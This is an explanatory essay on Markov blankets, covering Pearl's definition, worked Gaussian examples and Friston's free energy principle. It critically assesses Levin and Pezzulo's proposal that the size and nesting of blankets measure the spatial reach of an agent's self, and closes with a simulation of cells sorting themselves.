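# Nested Markov blankets as a measure of an agent's spatial extent, and the instrumentalist critique

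## What a Markov blanket is

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets. Someone who already knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term in 1988 for probabilistic models, where a variable's blanket is the part of the model one needs to look at to predict that variable. In *Life as we know it* (2013), the neuroscientist Karl Friston applied the idea to physical boundaries, treating the surface of a cell as a Markov blanket between the cell's chemistry and its surroundings. He argued that anything with such a boundary will look as if it is inferring what goes on outside.

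Biologists and philosophers have since extended this idea. If a cell has a blanket, an organ built of cells may have one too, and so may an animal or a group of animals. Some hold that the size and nesting of these blankets show how far an agent's self and control reach. Critics reply that a blanket belongs to a modeller's description, and that the system itself need not contain such a boundary. Much of the disagreement stems from details of the definition, and the mathematics is simple enough to do by hand.

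### Conditional independence

Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given a third, C, if, once the value of C is known, learning B gives no further information about A. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

p(A, B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C), or equivalently p(A | B, C) = p(A | C).

A and B may still be closely correlated when C is unknown. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size (A) and reading ability (B) rise together because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among children of exactly the same age (C), shoe size doesn't help predict reading ability.

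### Pearl's definition

*Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) extends Pearl's definition from a single variable to a set of them. Let T be a set of variables in a model. A set M of other variables in the model is a Markov blanket of T if, given M, T is conditionally independent of all the remaining variables. If no smaller subset of M is also a Markov blanket of T, M is a Markov boundary of T.

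Only the minimal blanket can be informative about extent, because the definition allows a blanket to include any number of unnecessary variables. All the other variables in the model trivially form a blanket of T, since none are left outside it. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) gives a less trivial example, in which a variable has one blanket of four members and another of three.

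Pearl worked with directed graphs, in which an arrow runs from each variable (a parent) to the variables that depend directly on it (its children). In such a graph there is a recipe for finding a blanket: take the variable's parents, its children, and its children's other parents. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, illustrate it with seven numbered nodes. Node 5 has parents 2 and 3 and children 6 and 7, and node 4 is another parent of one of those children. The blanket of node 5 is therefore {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}. Node 1 is outside it, and for anyone who knows the five blanket nodes, node 1 adds nothing about node 5. (The caption describes node 4 as belonging to the "parents' children", a slip for the children's other parents.)

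As well as the target's parents and children, the blanket must include the children's other parents. These may otherwise be independent of the target, but knowing an effect can make its independent causes dependent. Suppose a car has a flat battery one morning in ten and an empty tank one morning in ten, independently, and fails to start if it has either fault. On a morning when it fails, the chance of a flat battery is 0.1/0.19, about 53 per cent. If the driver then finds the tank empty, the chance drops back to 10 per cent. Once the failure is known, the state of the tank changes the probability of a flat battery, so a blanket around "battery" that includes "fails to start" must include "tank" as well.

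Liu and Liu also state that the minimal blanket is unique unless two variables, or groups of variables, carry the same information about the target, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings from the same thermometer do. Either one can then serve in the blanket, so there are two minimal blankets. Where no such duplication occurs, one can get a blanket for a set of variables by pooling the blankets of its members and removing the members themselves.

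### A chain of four variables

In a simple example, identical springs join four beads in a row and tie the end beads to fixed walls. Heat jostles the beads, and x1 to x4 are their displacements from rest. In suitable units, these displacements follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the covariance matrix on the right below. Its off-diagonal entries measure how much two beads move together, and its diagonal entries are the variances of each bead. The matrix on the left is its inverse, the precision matrix.

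```
          precision                  covariance
x1     2   -1    0    0        0.8   0.6   0.4   0.2
x2    -1    2   -1    0        0.6   1.2   0.8   0.4
x3     0   -1    2   -1        0.4   0.8   1.2   0.6
x4     0    0   -1    2        0.2   0.4   0.6   0.8
```

The covariance matrix contains no zeros, so every bead moves to some degree with every other. The correlation between the end beads is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The precision matrix has a zero for every pair of beads without a spring between them. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) show in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* that, for Gaussian variables, a blanket separates two sets exactly when every precision entry linking one set to the other is zero. Their example has three variables; the chain here adds a fourth and reverses the signs so that neighbours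 move the same way. Critics of Friston's programme also accept this test and use it in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021).

We can apply the test to the beads by taking the covariance between two of them and subtracting the part that runs through a third, which leaves their covariance with the third held fixed. With x2 fixed, the covariance between x1 and x4 is 0.2 − (0.6 × 0.4)/1.2 = 0, and between x1 and x3 it is 0.4 − (0.6 × 0.8)/1.2 = 0. So x2 screens x1 from x3 and x4, and {x2} is a blanket around x1.

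If x3 is fixed instead, the remaining covariance between x1 and x4 is 0.2 − (0.4 × 0.6)/1.2 = 0, and between x2 and x4 it is 0.4 − (0.8 × 0.6)/1.2 = 0. So x3 screens the pair {x1, x2} from x4. Liu and Liu's rule gives the same answer. The blanket of x1 is {x2} and the blanket of x2 is {x1, x3}, so pooling the two and removing x1 and x2 leaves {x3}.

Someone who sees only that bead 1 has moved 2 units should expect bead 4 to have moved 0.5 units. Someone who sees that bead 3 has moved 3 units should expect bead 4 to have moved 1.5 units, however far beads 1 and 2 have moved.

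Two features of this toy case recur in the biology. First, the inside and outside can remain correlated despite the blanket. The end beads have a correlation of 0.25, which the blanket accounts for but does not remove. Second, the same four beads contain a blanket around one bead and another around two, and nothing in the matrix marks either as the real edge. The matrix also does not determine which side is the inside, since conditional independence is symmetrical and x4 could be called the "system" just as well as x1.

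### Systems that change in time

A matrix like this describes how the variables are distributed, but not how they affect one another over time. In 2013, Friston started instead with equations of motion, in which each state changes partly because of other states and partly at random. He then sorted the states into four kinds according to which may influence which. Internal states belong to the system, external states belong to its surroundings, and sensory and active states together make up the blanket.

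The table follows the equations in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020), which uses a cell as its example.

| Kind of state | Its change may depend on | In a cell |
|---|---|---|
| External | external, sensory and active states | the surrounding medium |
| Sensory | external, sensory and active states | receptors on the membrane |
| Active | sensory, active and internal states | filaments of the cell's skeleton, beneath the membrane |
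| Internal | sensory, active and internal states | chemistry inside the cell, such as the reading of genes |

The absence of certain direct influences defines the partition. External states never act directly on internal or active states, and internal states never act directly on external or sensory ones. All other direct influences are allowed, and together they form a loop. A nutrient outside the cell binds to a receptor, the receptor alters the chemistry inside it, the chemistry rearranges the filaments, and the filaments move the cell to a place where it meets different nutrients. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) adds that the partition still holds if some of the permitted influences are missing, but not if a forbidden one is added.

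*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that the blanket is split in two because four sets are the fewest that allow one-way influences between the blanket and what lies on either side of it. The split makes the picture look more like an agent with senses and limbs, but the earlier symmetry remains. Swapping "internal" with "external" and "sensory" with "active" leaves the table unchanged, so the equations alone would also allow the medium to be the agent and the cell its environment.

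Friston added the condition that the pattern of which states influence which must change slowly compared with the states themselves. He argued that a cell surface meets this condition but a candle flame does not, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once.

Pearl's definition relies on conditional independence, which is a property of a probability distribution, whereas this picture describes a system by its equations of motion. To connect the two, Friston assumed that the system settles down, so that the share of time it spends in each configuration stops changing. Those shares then serve as probabilities, and together they form what later papers call the steady-state density. He also assumed that the missing influences would imply conditional independence within that density. Heins and Da Costa (2022) acknowledge in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*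 that this does not always hold, and how often it holds in real systems is a separate question.

### The free energy principle in outline

Friston wanted a blanket for a larger thesis, the free energy principle, which holds that a system that keeps its boundary over time can be described as if it infers the causes of its sensory states. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) sets out the argument step by step, starting from the assumptions that the system has a steady state and a blanket. The principle describes how a system must behave at its steady state, but does not explain how the system reaches that state.

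Call the surprise of a state the negative logarithm of its probability under the steady-state density, so that rarely visited states have high surprise. Random knocks keep pushing the system towards unusual states, and if it is to stay the kind of thing it is, its own motion has to bring it back, which means towards lower surprise on average. Surprise is awkward to work with, because computing it would mean averaging over external states that are hidden behind the blanket. Free energy is a substitute that never falls below it:

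free energy = surprise + divergence.

The theorist associates the system's internal state with a probability distribution over external states. The divergence measures how far this distribution is from the correct one, given the state of the blanket. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. This free energy is a quantity from information theory and, as *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) cautions, not the free energy of physics.

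A hypothetical bacterium shows how the bound behaves. It spends 80 per cent of its time near food, and its receptor fires 90 per cent of the time near food and 10 per cent elsewhere. These figures make up a generative model, a probabilistic model of how external states produce sensory ones. They imply that the receptor is silent 26 per cent of the time, so silence has a surprise of −ln 0.26 = 1.347. Given silence, the correct probability of food is 31 per cent. If the internal state still corresponds to 80 per cent, the divergence is 0.516 and the free energy is 1.863. An internal change that brings the figure to 31 per cent lowers the free energy to 1.347, and no internal change can lower it further. But if the bacterium swims to a place where the receptor fires, the surprise itself falls to −ln 0.74 = 0.301. Kirchhoff and colleagues liken the internal adjustment to perception and the swimming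 to action.

The mathematics supplies a correspondence between inside and outside, but how literally to call this "inference" is a separate question. The beads have such a correspondence. If x1 is internal and x2 is the blanket, beads 3 and 4 are external. When x2 is 1.2, the average positions of beads 1, 3 and 4 are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The proportions are the same for any other value of x2, so multiplying the average for bead 1 by 4/3 gives the average for bead 3, and multiplying it by 2/3 gives the average for bead 4. Da Costa and colleagues call such a rule a synchronisation map. It exists whenever two blanket states that give the same average inside also give the same average outside. Bead 1 can accurately be described as encoding an estimate of where bead 4 is, although nobody supposes that the bead is estimating anything.

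Proponents mostly word the claim cautiously. Friston wrote in 2013 that internal states "will appear to" engage in inference, Millidge and colleagues write that a system "can be construed as" performing it, and Palacios and colleagues say an organism will look as if it is gathering evidence for its own existence. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that the description covers coupled pendulums. On this reading, the principle is modest, and having a blanket is no sign of a mind. Some researchers make the stronger claim that blankets are physical boundaries between agent and world. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues propose distinguishing the statistical tool ("Pearl blankets") from the supposed boundary ("Friston blankets").

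### When a blanket is a surface in space

The definition of a blanket does not involve spatial location. The precision matrix of the four beads could also describe the concentrations of four chemicals in a stirred flask, if each concentration depended directly only on those of its neighbours in a sequence of reactions. The second chemical would screen the first from the third and fourth, just as bead 2 does. But all four chemicals would fill the same volume, and no surface in the flask would correspond to the blanket.

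Palacios and colleagues write that a blanket is "just a set of states that separates internal and external states", and that it becomes a spatial boundary when the strength of interactions depends on distance. They compare three arrangements. In the first, every state acts on every other regardless of distance, so no set is separate from the rest and there is no blanket. In the second, forces are short-range and two clusters sit far apart. The clusters are independent, but they exchange nothing, so they can't model an organism, which has to feed. In the third, forces are short-range and a layer of states lies between the two clusters. One cluster can influence the other only through this layer, so the statistical and spatial boundaries coincide. Their standard example is a cell membrane.

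Friston's 2013 simulation belongs to the third arrangement. He simulated 128 moving, interacting particles, and the states representing their chemistry were coupled only between particles less than one unit of distance apart. He took the eight most interconnected particles as internal and found their blanket by Pearl's rule, which takes the parents, children and children's other parents. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones like a membrane. Much of this result follows from the set-up, because Friston chose the number of internal particles and allowed only near neighbours to be coupled, so the blanket of a tight cluster was bound to lie close around it.

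A single long-range link can make a Markov blanket differ from a spatial boundary. If an extra spring connects bead 1 to bead 4, the precision entry for that pair becomes −1, and the blanket of bead 1 grows from {x2} to {x2, x4}. Those two beads do not spatially enclose bead 1. Bead 3 lies between them even though it counts as outside, and bead 1 does not, even though it counts as inside. Nerves and hormones are also long-range links, so the blankets of large animals can be spatially scattered. Palacios and colleagues suggest that the brain's blanket might include all of its sensory receptors and the junctions where nerves meet muscles, which would spread it from the retina to the soles of the feet.

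## The proposal that a blanket's size measures an agent's reach

One can also ask how far an animal's concerns extend, whatever the shape of its blanket. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, started from that question in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), where he proposed that a self extends as far as the events it can "measure, model, and try to affect". He called this limit a cognitive "light cone", after the light cones of relativity theory, which mark out the events that can influence a given event or be influenced by it.

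Levin uses "goal" in an engineer's sense. A system has a goal if it compares its current state with a set point and acts to reduce the difference until it is gone, whether or not it is aware of doing so. His light cone diagram puts time on the vertical axis and space, reduced to one dimension, on the horizontal. The agent is in the middle, at the present moment. The region below it covers what it remembers, the region above covers what it can anticipate, and the width shows how far away it can measure events and try to regulate them. A tick's region is small in every direction. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin thinks nobody could get it to care about something several miles away or two weeks ahead. Humans plan for decades and sometimes act on a planetary scale. Levin calls the scheme "semi-quantitative". The placements are his own estimates, and he leaves it to future work to fill in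 the diagrams with behavioural data.

### Cells that build organs

Levin's case for selves of different sizes rests on evidence from embryos and regenerating animals. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a lost limb from wherever it was cut and stops when the limb is complete. When experimenters displace the organs of a tadpole's face, the eyes and jaws move along unusual paths and still form a largely normal frog face. In a developing kidney, a ring of about ten cells usually forms the wall of a tubule. If experimenters make the cells abnormally large, a single cell bends around on itself to form a channel of the same diameter.

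In each case the tissue reaches the usual anatomy from an unusual starting point or by an unusual mechanism, as one would expect of a system whose set point is the shape of an organ. No single cell has a state that corresponds to the length of a limb, so Levin attributes the goal of reaching that shape to the cells as a group.

A group of cells can regulate a limb only if information about the limb passes between them. Levin gives most weight to gap junctions, channels that join the interiors of neighbouring cells and let ions and small molecules through. Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, and the junctions bring the voltages of neighbours closer together. Suppose a cell's own ion channels would hold it at −10 millivolts, while its neighbours stay at −50. If the junctions conduct three times as well as the cell's own channels, the cell settles at (−10 + 3 × −50)/4 = −40 millivolts.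 If the junctions close, it returns to −10. *Bioelectrical Signals and Ion Channels in the Modeling of Multicellular Patterns* (Cervera, Alcaraz and Mafe, 2016) models small groups of cells joined in this way. In its simulations, regions with abnormal voltages could return to normal.

Signals that cross a gap junction also carry no mark of where they came from. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, give the example of an injury causing a spike of calcium in one cell. Once the calcium spreads to a neighboring cell, that cell cannot distinguish it from calcium caused by its own injury, and both cells respond. Levin argues that a coupled tissue becomes a larger individual in this way, because all its cells respond to the same events, including those at its far edge.

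Early embryos provide some evidence that cells act as a unit. The regions to the left and right of the midline normally switch on different genes. When experimenters disrupt the signals that determine which side is which, each region becomes left or right at random, but all of its cells take on the same identity. If each cell determined its identity separately, the result would be a speckled mixture of the two.

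### Cancer as a shrunken self

If coupling enlarges a self, losing it should shrink the self, and Levin interprets cancer as such a loss. A cell that has lost contact with its neighbours treats the rest of the body as its environment. The structure it works to maintain shrinks from an organ to a single cell. Its time scale also shrinks, from the decades over which tissues repair the body to perhaps a year, by which time the tumour may have killed its host. On this view, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, but it works for a smaller self.

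The account predicts that a breakdown in communication can cause cancer in genetically normal cells, and that restoring communication can suppress cancer even where the genes promote it. Levin cites support for both. A plastic barrier between cells induces tumours but the same plastic in powder form does not, so the separation seems to matter rather than the material. In genetically normal tadpoles, experimenters turned pigment cells into something like a spreading cancer just by depolarising a particular population of cells (making their voltage less negative). Conversely, human cancer genes that normally cause tumours fail to do so when experimenters make the voltage more negative. *Beyond Neurons* (2021) reports that the effect can act over long distances, since depolarising cells in a tadpole's head is enough to transform pigment cells in its tail.

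These results are good evidence that electrical communication across the body helps control whether cells behave like a tumour. They fit less well with the idea of a shrinking self. The pigment cells in the tail change because of something that happened in the head, so they can't have lost all communication with it. Levin also reports that either all of an animal's pigment cells convert or none do, which looks more like body-wide coordination than like cells breaking away one by one.

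Evidence that electricity plays a role in cancer does not by itself favour Levin's interpretation. *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* (2026) cites reviews that link potassium, sodium, calcium and chloride channels to uncontrolled growth and invasion, but biologists can study those links without the idea of a self. Levin judges a metaphor by whether it improves prediction and control. By that standard, describing cancer as a shrinking self should suggest experiments that describing it as lost or altered communication would not. The predictions above seem to follow from changes in communication alone.

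### From light cones to blankets

Markov blankets play a small part in the 2019 paper, where Levin uses the term for the body that surrounds a stem cell and shields it from surprises. Pezzulo and Levin make the explicit claim about size in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026). They write that the blanket describes an organism's ability to model and control its environment and so determines the span of its cognitive light cone. In their view, it also marks the boundary of what the agent tries to manage, and so provides "a statistical measure of the scale of its Self".

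Their figure contrasts single and nested blankets. For single blankets, the caption applies the four-way division of states to both a cell and a mammal, whose brain pursues goals over longer times and larger distances. For nested blankets, one dotted circle surrounds a single cell and a larger one surrounds a group of cells. Within the larger circle, some cells serve as internal states, others as sensory states and others as active states, while the cells outside it are external. The caption suggests that colonies and social groups could also have blankets.

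The single case already raises a doubt, because if the same four-part scheme fits a cell and a mammal, something other than the scheme must account for the difference between their goals. Pezzulo and Levin also caution that nesting is one possible statistical description among others and need not lead to wider agency, since levels can compete or separate, as in cancer.

They do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it roughly as follows.

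1. Every agent has a Markov blanket.
2. The blanket divides the agent's self from its world.
3. Because physical interactions are mostly local, the blanket encloses a region of space.
4. What lies inside the blanket fixes what the agent can model and control.
5. So an agent with a larger blanket has a larger reach.

**Agents have blankets.** *Multiscale integration* (2019) argues that if a system exists, other things must in some sense be able to change without the system changing with them, and that conditional independence is a minimal way to express this. This argument applies to any system, so even if every organism has a blanket, many things that are not agents may have one too, and the reconstruction needs some way to tell them apart.

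A Markov blanket divides self from world, but its definition is symmetrical, so it does not determine which side is the self. *Multiscale integration* identifies the self by appeal to the system's own activity, which on its account creates the boundary and makes the system the kind of thing it is. Levin also co-authored a weaker view in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024). According to that paper, the extent of a self would be obvious if it simply ended at the skin or the cell membrane, but it is not obvious, and either the system or an outside observer has to construct a model of where the self ends. If that is right, the blanket can't determine the extent of the self without a prior decision about what to model.

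Local interaction gives a cell a spatial blanket, but long-range links such as nerves can scatter the blanket of a larger animal. Movement is also a problem, as Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, argues in a conversation partly reconstructed in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. If the variables in a model are the physical properties of small regions of space-time, a blanket is a fixed set of those regions and does not easily follow an entity that moves. One could pick out the regions along the path that a dog took across a field, but they would be the wrong regions if it had gone another way. Attaching the variables to the dog's particles avoids this problem, but the dog gains and loses particles as it eats, breathes and sheds hair.

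**What lies inside the blanket determines what the agent can model and control.** The argument depends mostly on this claim, which is partly correct. An agent can learn about the outside only through its sensory states and act on it only through its active states. Within a single system, adding parts to the inside also never reduces the information the inside carries about a given thing outside. So when cells join a network, the network carries at least as much information about any remaining external state as each cell did alone, which agrees with Levin's picture of coupled tissue.

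The chain of four beads shows how little we can infer about size from this. Knowing the position of bead 1 removes 6 per cent of the variance in the position of bead 4, and knowing the positions of beads 1 and 2 removes 17 per cent. But knowing the position of bead 2 alone also removes 17 per cent, because bead 2 screens off bead 1. The whole gain comes from including a bead closer to bead 4, not from having two beads inside instead of one. We also can't infer how two different systems compare, because a small system that is well placed can carry more information about something, and have more power to change it, than a large one that isn't.

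### Three kinds of extent

The word "reach" in the conclusion could refer to at least three things. One is the agent's enclosed extent, meaning the region or set of parts within its blanket. Another is its reach of control, meaning how far outside the blanket it can reliably cause effects. A third is the size of its goals, which the cognitive light cone represents.

Levin's 2019 definition combined control and goals, since it covered only events that a system can measure and tries to regulate. Three years later, Doctor and colleagues, including Levin, separated the two. They distinguish the "first-order boundary" of what an agent can sense and affect from a second-order boundary around its possible goals. An agent may care about states too distant for it ever to interact with, as when someone hopes that life thrives in another galaxy. It can also bring about states that it does not care about,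 as when someone with no goals concerning ants crushes them on the way to the shops.

Pezzulo and Levin's figures for single cells show the same gap. A cell's goals cover microns of space and minutes of memory and anticipation. Its influence on its surroundings, through movement and the chemicals it emits, covers a few millimetres and milliseconds. Its direct influence therefore extends much farther in space than its goals but covers a much shorter time, although Pezzulo and Levin add that such effects can compound into much wider ones.

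In the examples that make the proposal attractive, the blanket, the goal and the region the agent controls happen to have the same extent. When a tissue rebuilds a limb, the limb is part of the body that regulates it, so a blanket around the body encloses the goal, and the limb is within the body's control. Cancer also fits, because a cell that maintains only itself has a goal no larger than its own membrane.

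However, much of what organisms regulate lies outside them. Pezzulo and Levin's examples of goals include the local sugar concentration that a bacterium tracks and the global food prices that a human might try to stabilise. Both are external states, so a blanket around the bacterium or the human separates the regulator from what it regulates, and there is no general reason for the two to match in size.

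### A thermostat, a boulder, a dog and a bee

A thermostat measuring 8 by 8 by 2 centimetres might control the heating of a building of 10,000 cubic metres, nearly 80 million times its own volume. The theory allows for such a case, since Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, counts simple homeostatic circuits among the systems with set points that encode goals, though he warns against attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats.

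The size of a thermostat's goal depends on how the goal is described. One could describe it as a warm building, or as a few cubic centimetres of warm air next to the wall. If someone holds a hot lamp to the sensor, the heating goes off and the building cools, which suggests that the device really regulates only the nearby air. Its reach of control is large under either description, since it changes the temperature of the whole building. Neither the size of its goal nor its reach of control can be predicted from the size of its casing.

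A defender could draw the blanket around the boiler, the pipes and the rooms as well. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* similarly argues that a mind's boundary sometimes includes items in the environment. The blanket's size would then match the thermostat's reach, but only because somebody had first found out what the thermostat controls and drawn the blanket to fit.

A boulder has a large blanket but no reach as an agent. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) applies one definition of a blanket to a microscopic particle, a planet, a cell and a human being, which would also cover a boulder. A boulder 3 metres across has a volume of about 14 cubic metres, some 200 times that of an adult human. It can do a lot of damage if it rolls downhill, but it has no goals and does not correct its course when something deflects it.

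Pezzulo and Levin are writing about organisms and machines that solve problems, so it is fair to reply that their proposal doesn't apply to a boulder, which isn't an agent. But one finds out that a boulder has no goals by disturbing it and watching what happens, not by measuring the size of its blanket.

Agents of similar size can also differ greatly in reach. A mastiff can weigh as much as its owner, so their bodies enclose about the same volume. Yet by Levin's estimates, the dog's concerns end within a few miles and a couple of weeks, while the owner's may cover decades and much of the planet. The difference presumably lies in how their brains work. Pezzulo and Levin suggest this elsewhere in their paper, where they attribute the growth of the light cone to generative models that become deeper and represent longer stretches of past and future. This explanation does not depend on the blanket's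 size, and it seems better than one that does.

Pezzulo and Levin credit the honey bee with a sophisticated ability to pursue navigational goals over a relatively large spatial range, but with limited temporal depth. A bee is about a centimetre and a half long and may forage several kilometres from its hive, so its small body is no guide to its range. They use the example to make a different point, that the dimensions of a light cone need not vary together. Besides space and time, they list the complexity of an agent's goals, the variety of means it has for achieving them, and the range of others it cares about.

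Two light cones are hard to compare in size when one extends further in space and the other further in time. Levin suggested in 2019 comparing agents by the volume, in space and time, over which they measure, influence and connect events. A hypothetical agent that ranges over a circle of ground 3 kilometres in radius and plans one hour ahead has the same area times planning time as an agent with a radius of 100 metres that plans 900 hours (more than five weeks) ahead. The two would get the same score, although they are suited to very different problems.

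### Moving the blanket into a problem space

The best reply to these cases is that they rely on the wrong kind of size. Pezzulo and Levin say the blanket bounds a region of a "problem space", which need not be physical space. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) defines a space as a collection of states with some notion of distance between them. For example, the distance between two DNA sequences could be the number of positions at which their bases differ.

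One of Fields and Levin's examples is a flatworm in a solution of barium, which blocks the potassium channels its nerve cells depend on. The worm's head degenerates, and the remaining tail then grows a new head that tolerates barium. The new head differs from the old one in only a handful of gene transcripts. Worms do not meet barium in the wild, and their cells do not have time to try every combination of genes. Fields and Levin therefore describe the recovery as a search through the space of possible gene-expression patterns. How the worms do it is unknown. The example matters for the proposal because the distance the worms cover is in gene expression rather than physical space.

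Problem spaces handle the awkward cases quite well. The thermostat works along a single axis, temperature, so its region is small even if the building is large. The boulder does not steer towards any region. The bee has a large region in a space of navigational goals, and the size of its body does not matter. The reply also fits Levin's wider theory, in which metabolism, regeneration and ordinary behaviour are all ways of navigating some space.

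Measuring a blanket in a problem space gives up the claim to measure spatial extent. A blanket in a space of gene-expression patterns does not show where in the world an agent begins or ends, and a region that is large in that space may belong to a single cell. Different problem spaces also have no common unit. The flatworm's change in twelve gene transcripts can't be compared with the bee's flight of 3 kilometres, so one can't say which animal has the larger self. The choice of space also depends partly on the observer. Fields and Levin accept this and say that several observers' problem spaces could be equally useful for the same system. A size that changes with the chosen space and distance measure is not a property of the agent alone, although the usefulness of a space can still be an empirical matter.

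A more basic mismatch is that a blanket sorts variables into sets, whereas a goal picks out values of those variables. Two thermostats of the same make have the same variables and the same blanket, even if one holds a room between 19 and 21 degrees and the other lets it drift between 10 and 30. Recovering these ranges from the steady-state density, which describes how often a system occupies each of its states, would perversely give the better thermostat the smaller self, because it keeps to the narrower range.

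### Which numbers a blanket could supply

Pezzulo and Levin use the phrase "statistical measure" without giving a formula. The simplest candidate is the volume a blanket encloses. This works only if the blanket forms a closed surface in physical space, and it gives a large boulder a greater reach than a human.

One could also measure a blanket's size by the number of internal states, but that number depends on how finely one describes the system. One model may represent a cell by its voltage alone, while another represents the same cell, with the same membrane, by the concentrations of a thousand chemicals. Counting everything at a fixed level of detail, such as atom by atom, makes different systems comparable, but the count then mostly tracks how much matter they contain.

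Levels of nesting reflect organisation rather than bulk, but their number may be a poor measure of an agent's reach. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) lists nested blankets in the brain from single neurons up through cortical microcircuits, cortical layers and brain regions to whole-brain networks, and from the neuron down to dendrites, synapses and the surfaces of the cell's skeleton. A modeller could merge some of these levels or add others. Even with an agreed list, a mouse would probably score the same as a human, because its brain also has neurons, circuits, layers, regions and networks.

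One well-defined number comes from Fields and colleagues, who describe the boundary between a system and its environment as a set of N two-valued units, each of which one side sets and the other reads. At most N bits can cross in an exchange, so N measures the width of the channel. With N = 20 there are 2²⁰ possible patterns, or about a million, and a system with only this channel cannot distinguish more than that many situations at a time. This limits what the system can model but does not limit distance, since one bit from a smoke alarm may concern a fire on any floor of a skyscraper.

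The volume in space and time that Levin proposed in 2019 is closer to the ordinary meaning of "reach", but it describes the light cone, not the blanket. An experimenter would estimate it from behaviour, by measuring how far away and how far ahead in time an animal responds to events and works to change them. Researchers could then test the later claim by fixing a definition of blanket size in advance, applying it to a range of organisms, and checking whether it predicts the volumes estimated from behaviour. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2026 one reports such a comparison.

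## How small blankets combine into larger ones

Pezzulo and Levin draw nested blankets on the assumption that small systems with blankets can combine into a larger system that also has one. Their proposal depends on this assumption, but if almost any collection of parts can combine this way, a larger blanket is weak evidence of a larger self.

### The recursive step

Suppose there are many cells, each with internal states and a blanket. We can treat each cell, blanket included, as a single unit and ignore what goes on inside it. If these units divide into internal, sensory, active and external ones, as the states of a single cell do, with no direct influence between the internal and external units, then the sensory and active units form a blanket around the internal ones. The whole group can then serve as one unit at the next scale up. Palacios and colleagues call the result a Markov blanket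 of Markov blankets.

A unit's role in the group is separate from the roles of its own parts. An accountant who never deals with customers has eyes and hands but is internal to the firm. Similarly, a cell deep inside an organ has receptors on its surface but is internal to the organ.

*Markov Blankets in the Brain* uses nerve cells as an example, with standard equations for their behaviour. For one neuron, the internal states are the conductances of its ion channels, meaning how easily ions pass through them. The neuron's voltage is the active state, and the voltages of the neurons that signal to it are the sensory states. For a cortical column, a small block of brain tissue with many neurons, the blanket consists of the populations of neurons that connect it to other columns. The variables in the blanket therefore change with the scale, and the paper treats no scale as privileged.

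Not every collection of cells has a Markov blanket at the level of the group. Palacios and colleagues suggest that having one distinguishes a multicellular organism from a dish of cultured cells.

### Slow wholes and fast parts

Kirchhoff and colleagues add that it makes sense to speak of an ensemble blanket only when the group's collective behaviour feeds back on the parts and helps to sustain the whole. They take this mechanism from synergetics, the physicist Hermann Haken's theory of how order forms in systems with many parts. The parts together produce a large-scale pattern, which a theorist can summarise with a few numbers called order parameters. The pattern changes slowly and constrains the fast behaviour of the parts.

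In rhythmic applause, for example, the rhythm consists only of individual claps, but once it exists, people adjust their clapping to match it. A clap takes a fraction of a second, while the tempo drifts over many seconds, so the tempo is practically fixed for anyone deciding when to clap next. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the ensemble blanket the same role as the tempo. An organ's cells keep their own boundaries, while the organ's slower dynamics hold them in a coordinated pattern.

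Non-living systems can have this kind of organisation too. One of their own examples is the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a chemical mixture forms moving bands of colour. So slow collective dynamics can't by themselves show that a group is an agent.

Kirchhoff and colleagues give only a brief argument that organisms really do have nested blankets. They argue that we can tell one organ from another, so each must have a blanket. Like the similar argument in *Multiscale integration*, this applies to far more than organisms. They acknowledge that they did not show larger blankets emerging from smaller ones, and refer readers to the simulations of Palacios and colleagues for that.

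### Sixteen cells that sort themselves

Palacios and colleagues first simulated 16 cells on a flat surface. Every cell could become internal, active or sensory, and each type released its own chemical signal. Each cell detected the signals of all the others, but the signals weakened exponentially with distance, to 37 per cent after one unit and 5 per cent after three.

All the cells shared a prior matrix, a table that specifies which signals a cell of each type should detect from the others.

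| Type of cell | Internal signal | Active signal | Sensory signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensory | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two zeros in the matrix represent the blanket, since they mean that internal and sensory cells should not receive each other's signals. The matrix does not specify which cell takes which role, how many cells of each type there are, or where they sit.

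Each cell began without a type. Its internal state assigned a probability to each of the three types, and these probabilities implied which signals it should detect. In this simulation, free energy is essentially the squared differences between the predicted and detected signals. A cell could reduce these differences by changing its probabilities, by changing what it released, or by moving.

Suppose a cell detects internal, active and sensory signals with strengths of 0.9, 1.1 and 0.1. An internal cell is predicted to detect strengths of 1, 1 and 0, and the squared differences from those predictions add up to 0.03. The total is 0.83 for an active cell and 1.63 for a sensory cell, so the probability shifts towards "internal". The process is partly self-fulfilling, because the cell then releases more of the internal signal, which changes what its neighbours detect and which types they become.

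The cells settled with one internal cell in the centre, a ring of active cells around it, and sensory cells on the outside. Internal and sensory cells each predict that they will receive none of the other's signal. Because signals fade with distance, these predictions are more accurate when the two types are far apart. Active cells predict all three signals and fit in between.

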